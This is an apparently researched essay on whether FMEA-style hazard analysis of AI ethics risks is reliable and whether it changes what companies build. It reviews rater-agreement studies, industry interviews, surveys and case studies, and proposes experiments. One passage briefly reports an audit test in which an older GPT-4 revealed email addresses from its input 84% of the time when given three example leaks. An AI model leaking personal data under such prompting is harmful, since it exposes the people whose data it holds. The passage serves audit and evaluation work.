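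*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) kept more of the conditions the same. At a London service for patients on the blood thinner warfarin, two groups of five met on the same day, with the same facilitators and diagram of the work. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group listed 72 risks using a version of FMEA, and the other listed 61 using a quicker method based on "what if" questions. Fewer than half of the risks on each list matched any on the other. The different methods may explain some of this difference.

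Overlap is also hard to measure. Two of the researchers independently judged which risks matched, and their kappa was only 0.48, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, one group listed staff being unaware of a patient's transport needs, while the other listed a failure to identify special requirements of any kind. The researchers eventually called this a partial match. Some of the disagreement between teams may therefore come from how broadly they describe a risk.

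Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a list is right. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the two antibiotic analyses with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that the teams hadn't listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often and that both teams had missed.

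### Do people give the same scores?

Starting from a shared list removes one source of disagreement, but people's scores still vary. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre individually scored 34 possible failures. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, occurrence or detectability differed by more than 5 points before the team discussed them. Suppose one person scores a failure 3 for severity, another scores it 9, and both give it a 5 on the other two scales. Their RPNs are 75 and 225, and on TAI-PRM's high-risk range the failure would be tolerated at the lower score but treated at the higher one.

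Profession makes a difference too. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025) had three medical physicists and three radiation therapists in Singapore score possible failures in a cancer treatment. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 again means perfect agreement. The physicists agreed well on severity in every part of the process, with an ICC of 0.83 to 0.95, but the ICC for their RPNs ranged from 0.46 to 0.95. In one part, agreement on detectability fell from 0.95 to 0.39 when the researchers included the therapists. Since therapists operate the system, they may know better which mistakes somebody would notice, so a hospital that left them out might get worse scores even though the scores would be more consistent.

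The best result for the method comes from an American cancer clinic. Bright, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, gave a second group of staff half an hour of training and the first group's list of failures. Only 5% of the average RPNs differed significantly between the groups, but the groups had only six and five members, so a statistical test could easily miss real differences. The second group also gave higher scores overall, with a mean RPN of 95 compared with 68. The first group had considered acting on the 33 items it scored above 92. By the second group's scores, more than half of all items would have been above that limit.

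Action-priority tables, which replace the RPN with a lookup, might reduce such problems. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) tested one with nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario, who scored 63 possible failures. The physicists never fully agreed, and they agreed least on detectability. Rangel and colleagues favour the table, partly because differences in scores seemed to affect it less, but their figures only partly support this. The table selected 8 failures for action using average scores and 38 using the worst score anyone gave, while the traditional method selected 24 and 30. Rewriting vague failures as concrete scenarios was more clearly helpful, as the scores then moved closer together.

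Scores from different organisations are even harder to compare. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* notes that studies use different scales, definitions and ways of combining scores, and advises against using the published scores for any analysis. A factory should be just as careful about adopting another company's limit for a tolerable RPN.

### Agreement on AI risks and incidents

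A wrong dose of radiation is a fairly clear harm, but people who rate an ethical failure may disagree about whether it is a harm at all, so their scores should vary more.

Agreement on technical hazards in AI can be high. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people from universities and industry practised on two examples, then used a common rubric to rate security threats to a payment system for AI agents. Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92% of the time. The raters didn't have to find the threats or decide what fairness means.

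Such percentages can also mislead, because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who each call 90% of threats "moderate" at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a language model rated the risk in 57 medical interactions twice. It gave the same rating 88% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16. The payment study also used measures that correct for chance, which makes its result more credible.

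Agreement was much lower in *MedSkillAudit* (2026), where two experts audited 75 add-on skills for AI agents in medical research. They gave the same rank to only 28 of the skills, and the ICC was 0.30.

Coding real incidents is closer to drawing the chain, because the coder has to connect a harm with a failure. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 reported incidents involving AI and children. On a random sample of 150, two coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. Alpha works much like kappa, and by convention a value between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. The coders found it especially hard to tell improper use from malicious use.

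In one of these incidents, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the main failure as poor reliability and noted that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the armed response. Another team could reasonably have called the missing check the main failure. That would move the incident from technical robustness to human oversight in the chain, and the obvious fix would be to have a person check the image before police respond rather than to improve the detector.

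The quality of the reports may explain some of the disagreement. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares security incidents, which engineers describe in technical advisories, with AI harms such as discrimination, which are mostly described in news summaries. It treats the figures for AI harms as less reliable.

Agreement also seems to depend on wording. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), language models judged whether medical answers contained various risks. Agreement (alpha) was between 0.53 and 0.71 for risks identifiable from specific words, such as a stated dosage. It was lower for overconfident claims (0.31) and high-alert medication (0.19), because both require clinical judgement.

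A company can therefore get more consistent results by describing hazards concretely, as the Ontario physicists did, but it could also get them by dropping whatever is hard to describe. Two people will agree more easily on whether a chatbot uses a patient's name than on whether it treats the patient with respect.

Using a language model as the rater is another way to get consistency. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) compared a model's labels for responses to AI incidents with those of two people, and the model agreed with each person more than the two people agreed with each other. That could make it a useful extra rater, but a company that used only the model would no longer see where people disagree.

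### Is disagreement useful?

Defenders of the chain can reply that disagreements are worth knowing about if someone records and discusses them. The AIOLIA project asked each group to write down disagreements about its components, and Bayerl and colleagues recommend keeping such records so that people can revisit decisions. The physicists in Ontario kept their individual scores for a similar reason, because their centres use different equipment and procedures.

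The reply fits some of the evidence well. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses on mental health. Their ICC was 0.27 overall and 0.09 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers. The disagreement was systematic because the experts held different views about what AI should do for patients. More training with the rating scale wouldn't necessarily have changed those views, and averaging the scores would have hidden them.

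The reply is convincing when the goal is to find hazards. Both groups at the London clinic listed important risks, so a manager who merged the lists would know more than one who relied on either list alone. This supports Rismani and colleagues' advice for STPA, which is to have several analysts make separate lists and compare them.

The reply works less well for scores, because somebody has to make a decision. Suppose managers rate the severity of secretly monitoring workers as 3 and the works council rates it as 9. Recording both scores is better than recording an average of 6, which neither group believes. But if the managers decide whether the monitoring continues, the record does little for the workers unless they can use it to challenge the decision.

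Accepting disagreement also means giving up some of the chain's intended benefits. If competent teams can produce very different registers, a regulator can't tell from one register whether a company searched properly, and a customer can't compare two suppliers' scores. The trace from a control to its moral reason would still record what one team thought, but it would be weak evidence that the principle requires that control.

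### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers could test the whole chain on AI systems whose problems emerged only after launch. For example, they could give 20 teams the documents that existed before a little-known recruitment tool launched. Half the teams would follow the chain, and the other half would get only a list of principles and an instruction to find and rank what could go wrong. Each team would have five members, the same mix of professions as the other teams, and at least one person from a group that the tool affects.

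The teams that follow the chain would work in three stages:

1. They translate the principles into requirements.
2. They search for hazards, all starting from the same requirements, which the researchers supply.
3. They score the same set of hazards and decide which to treat.

Giving teams the same starting point at each stage would keep an early disagreement from affecting later stages, so the researchers could tell which link is unstable. The teams with only a list of principles would get the same set of hazards at the end, so that their decisions could be compared. People who don't know which team wrote which list would judge whether two hazards match, and the researchers would report how often those judges agree. For scores, it matters most whether teams make the same decisions, since two teams can have different RPNs and still fix the same things.

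The last step would be to compare each team's own list of hazards with the problems that occurred. If each team needed six hours, as the FMEA group in London did, the experiment would take about 600 hours of participants' time per system.

Companies would have a good reason to use the chain if the teams that followed it agreed more often and also found more of the real problems. If those teams agreed more often but missed the same real problems, the chain would be narrowing their search. If they did no better than the teams with a list of principles, a company could skip the scoring and spend the time on a second team.

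## Does the chain change what organisations build?

Even if every team drew the same chain, a company could fill in its risk register and then build exactly what it had already planned. This wouldn't be clear from the register, because engineers may have added some of the listed controls anyway. To measure the chain's effect, researchers would have to compare what teams build with and without it, which almost nobody has done. Most of the evidence comes from asking people about their own work.

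### Interviews from 2022

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022 for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. All of them worked on the ethical risks of machine learning, mostly as researchers, advisers or managers, and only two were engineers. Rismani later co-wrote the PHASE guideline for STPA.

Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but a review could easily leave a product unchanged. The people who spotted ethical risks often worked outside the product teams, and some had no power to act on what they found. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and one ethics analyst described the job as "work that can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch". There were also no clear guidelines on which fixes were essential and which could wait, and some would take months or even years, so product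 teams largely decided which fixes to make.

The chain could partly help, because a register with owners and priorities makes it clearer who has to fix what, and in which order. But it doesn't change the owners' incentives, so someone whose performance review depends on launching by June still has a reason to score a hazard as tolerable.

The interviewers then introduced FMEA and STPA for about five minutes each, using a car tyre and a new surgical technique as examples, and asked for first impressions.

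| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages | Has clear, ordered steps; resembles exercises that some participants already did | Starts from stakeholders and what they could lose; places the model in a larger decision process |
| Drawbacks | Gives little guidance on the social setting; large models are hard to divide into functions | Simplifies social relationships; boundaries are hard to draw, for instance around ecological harm |
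| Obstacles to adoption | Conflicts with the speed and incentives of product teams | The same, plus more training and more coordination between teams |

Participants broadly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to their work. They were less sure how either would work for a model with no fixed use. Some asked whether they should protect the company's interests or the users' when describing the effect of a failure. One researcher pointed out that nobody may know whether a future harm is 10% or 90% likely, which would make an occurrence score close to a guess. A product manager thought the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to hire a different type of person.

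Rismani and colleagues also doubt that FMEA or STPA would lead a company to question whether it should build a product. They give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Either method could make the software slightly safer, but neither would address the objection to automating that judgement.

Most participants had never used these methods for this purpose, and none were safety engineers. Their opinions are decent evidence that the methods appeal to people who do this work, but not that the methods change products.

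An earlier, smaller study has a little more evidence from people who had seen hazard analysis in practice. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic approached 37 people and interviewed the eight who agreed: four people in industry, three consultants and a university teacher. Two of the eight asked to see the questions in advance. Martelaro and colleagues suspect that the topic is sensitive because a company that knows about a risk may be liable for it. The wish to avoid blame had even discouraged some organisations from looking for hazards. This is a serious problem for the chain, because a good risk register is a written record of what the company knew.

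Only one of the eight participants described a formal process that their company tracked, and the process had difficulty keeping up with the pace of development. The company used spreadsheets because it wouldn't pay for specialised software. Another participant had tried a new method of hazard analysis at a company that liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated to finish on time. One team left its designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". One company paid a bonus to employees who had reported a potential failure that later happened, which rewards predicting failures more than preventing them.

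A consultant gave the most direct support for the worry about paperwork, complaining that some organisations analyse hazards mainly to placate newer staff.

Both studies found that people cared about risks but lacked time and incentives, but the studies differ on the methods. People who had just heard of FMEA or STPA for this purpose were fairly optimistic, while the few who described attempts to use formal methods mostly reported trouble. The difficulties may appear once a team has a deadline, though so few people are weak evidence for this.

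### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Both sets of interviews predate ChatGPT, and company practice has changed a lot since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published up to August 2025. In the early studies, many developers had never tested a system for fairness, and some who found a bias did so by chance. In studies published since 2023, many developers describe established procedures. Some teams now look for bias in the training data while they are still deciding what problem the system should solve. If that is accurate, it matters for design, because changes are easiest to make at that stage.

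Documentation has changed too. Some companies make it part of employees' performance targets, and some teams keep databases of user-reported failures. But staff in several studies said that records quickly go out of date when models change, that it is unclear who is responsible for them, and that writing them could become a compliance exercise. The few studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided enough support or expertise to do it.

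The main limitation of this literature is that it relies on what people say. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two were controlled experiments. After training in responsible AI, people may describe their work differently even if they build the same things. Deng and colleagues call for more long-term studies inside organisations.

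Surveys suggest that companies are quickly adopting formal policies on responsible AI. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that the share of businesses without such policies fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. When asked what influences their practice, 36% cited ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, and 33% cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The main obstacles were gaps in knowledge (59%) and limited budgets (48%), much as in the 2022 interviews.

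A company can have a policy without using it. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises a McKinsey survey, from the same index, that rates companies on a four-level scale. Level 2 means they are integrating responsible AI practices, and level 3 means all the necessary practices are in place. The average in 2025 was 2.3, up from 2. *A view from DC*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that more organisations than in 2024 said their policies had improved business outcomes. A policy could improve those outcomes by reassuring customers, without changing the product.

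The consultancy BCG, which runs surveys on the subject with MIT Sloan Management Review, says many companies are chasing "the label, not the substance". Consultants have a commercial reason to fault their clients' programmes, but better data would be hard to find. Stanford HAI reports that there are no standardised data for tracking fairness, privacy or explainability over time, so nobody can check whether companies with new policies now build fairer systems. There also seems to be no published figure for how many companies use FMEA or STPA on ethical hazards.

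Audits should be more informative than surveys because an auditor examines an actual system, but the results usually belong to the client. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, whose company has audited algorithms for over ten years, complain that most lists of AI risks only list them, and they work through one risk and grade it. They use published test results for an old version of GPT-4. The model never revealed email addresses from its input in the basic test, but did so 84% of the time when given three examples of such a leak. They gave it an E for this, the worst grade.

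The example ends with the grade. It doesn't come from a client's audit, so there was no client to fix anything. An audit company could help a great deal by publishing how many of its findings led to a change in the product, without naming clients.

### What the ASSISTANT project can show

The partners in the ASSISTANT project tried TAI-PRM on several AI components, and their comments led to improvements to the method over several rounds. No changes to the components are documented.

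The one example that Vyhmeister and González-Castañé describe in detail is the human detection component, which the team left unchanged.

The team left the component unchanged after its analysis. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a good analysis may find nothing to fix, and the component was at an early stage. But the result depended heavily on which limits the team applied, so it is weak evidence that the component was safe enough and no evidence that TAI-PRM improved it.

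The case does show that a team can follow the method from start to finish on a real component, even without failure records. Feedback emphasised the human side of risk management, and Vyhmeister and González-Castañé expect that companies will need considerable training and effort to change how their teams work.

The published account reports no comparison group, so it can't show whether TAI-PRM works better than something simpler. The same engineers might have found the same seven failure modes by listing risks for an afternoon without it. They might also have found others, such as the privacy problem of watching people at work, which the team didn't score. The partners who tried the method had also helped to shape it, so it probably suits them better than it would suit another factory.

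Vyhmeister and González-Castañé present the example as showing that the method is effective, but it supports only the claim that the method is workable. A case in which the team had redesigned the camera would look more impressive, but it would have much the same weakness without a record of what the engineers had planned beforehand.

### Assessing a diabetes tool during its development

Many genetic variants each have a small effect on a person's risk of type 2 diabetes. A polygenic risk score adds these effects up, but a doctor can't tell from the score alone which genes matter most. Researchers at Seoul National University therefore built XPRS, a tool that shows how much each gene and variant contributes to the score. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) describes an ethical assessment of XPRS that began while the tool was still a prototype.

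Three groups worked in parallel on medicine, on technology, and on ethics, law and human rights. Each first described problems in its own words, then matched them to the EU expert group's principles and requirements. This almost reverses the chain, which starts with principles. Two of the tool's developers were in the medical group, which made the assessment less independent but gave it a better chance of influencing the design.

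| Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| It is unclear which medical decisions the score should support | Define how doctors would use it, with advice from diabetes specialists and family doctors |
| Doctors may misread the genetic displays and misinform patients | Design separate explanations for doctors and patients |
| The training data come from East Asian populations | Warn users when a person falls outside the range of the training data |
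| The tool may use more genetic data than it needs | Test whether a smaller amount predicts almost as well |
| Accuracy may decline during use | Notify doctors and developers, and suspend the tool if accuracy falls below a medically acceptable level |

The first problem is probably the most important. An analyst who started from XPRS's components could find errors in the score without asking what a doctor should do with a correct one. However, an experienced doctor might ask that question under any method, so the problem may have been found because of who took part rather than because of the chain.

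The design changed mainly in its priorities. According to Beuthan and colleagues, the discussions reinforced the view that explanations should be a "first-class" design objective rather than an add-on. The medical group also came to see explanation as communicating with a particular person, so showing more genetic detail isn't always better. But XPRS was always meant to explain risk scores, so giving explanation a higher priority is a fairly modest change.

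The team also plans to study whether the explanations improve users' understanding and decisions, and intends to revise the interface based on the results. That could matter more than any of the listed recommendations. But Beuthan and colleagues say that feedback from reviewers informed this plan, so it can't be credited to the assessment alone. They describe no completed change to the tool itself, and they don't consider it ready for clinical use.

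The assessment needed a lot of expert time. To save some, the ethics group used ChatGPT to draft a list of human rights risks, based on the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method. The draft included points the group had missed, but it needed substantial correction. The group found it hard to review because no member could explain its contents or felt responsible for them. A company that produced its risk register this way would have one quickly, but might have nobody willing to defend a control that a manager wanted to remove.

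The diabetes case has no comparison group either, so it is hard to tell how the tool would have developed without the assessment. The case does suggest that involving developers early can influence their plans. In a year or two, Beuthan and colleagues could report which of their recommendations the developers carried out, to show whether the plans influenced the product.

### What a convincing test would measure

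Existing tests of related tools could be adapted to the chain. *AI LEGO* (2025) is a study of a tool that helps product teams find harms in early plans for AI systems. Developers drafted the plans, then product managers and designers reviewed them separately. Each participant used two versions of the tool and, as a baseline, an ordinary Google document. A test of the chain could use the same design, with a list of principles in a plain document as the baseline, and then ask the developers to revise their plans.

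In *RiskLens* (2026), 21 participants drew diagrams of how they would assess a product's risks, used a tool that recommends past incidents, and then revised their diagrams if they felt their approach had changed. This can show a change in how people think about a risk, but they might still release the same product.

A stronger test would follow real projects. Suppose a large company has 60 AI projects planned and assigns them at random to three groups of 20. One group follows the chain, one has the company's usual review, and one has the usual review with as many hours as the chain takes. The researchers would measure four things:

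| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found before release | Plant known faults in a test version of each system and count how many the team finds | Real hazards may be harder to find than planted ones |
| Designs altered | Save the plans beforehand, then have outsiders who don't know the groups judge each change | Some changes make a system worse |
| Incidents avoided | Monitor all the systems in the same way and count incidents relative to use | Serious incidents are rare |
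| Cost | Add up staff hours, delays and any loss of performance | Savings on later repairs are easy to overlook |

Altered designs are the most direct evidence that the chain does more than produce documents. The researchers should count cancelled projects as changes, since the best response to some hazards is not to build the system. They should also check after a year whether the changes have lasted. British police chiefs raised the threshold for face searches because of bias and reversed the decision a month later, so a study that ended two weeks after the increase would have recorded a success.

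Incidents are the outcome that matters most to the people affected, but they would be the hardest to study. Suppose one project in ten normally has a serious incident within a year, and the chain halves that rate. With 20 projects in each group, researchers would expect two incidents under the usual review and one under the chain, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, they would need about 435 projects in each group, far more than most companies have.

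Public incident totals can't replace such a study. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that documented AI incidents rose from 233 to 362 in 2025, while the share of organisations using AI reached 88%. The rise could reflect wider use, more dangerous systems or better reporting. A company that adopts the chain might even record more incidents, because monitoring is one of the steps.

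One group gets extra hours for the usual review because any method that makes people spend longer on risks should find more of them. Suppose each group has 20 systems and the researchers plant five faults in each. The usual review takes 40 hours per project and leads to 50 repairs in total. The chain takes 60 hours per project and leads to 60 repairs, so the ten extra repairs take 400 more hours, or 40 hours each. That may be worthwhile if it prevents a wrongful arrest or a missed diagnosis. But if the usual review leads to 58 repairs when it also gets 60 hours per project, most of the improvement comes from the additional time, and the company could get nearly the same result without adopting the chain.
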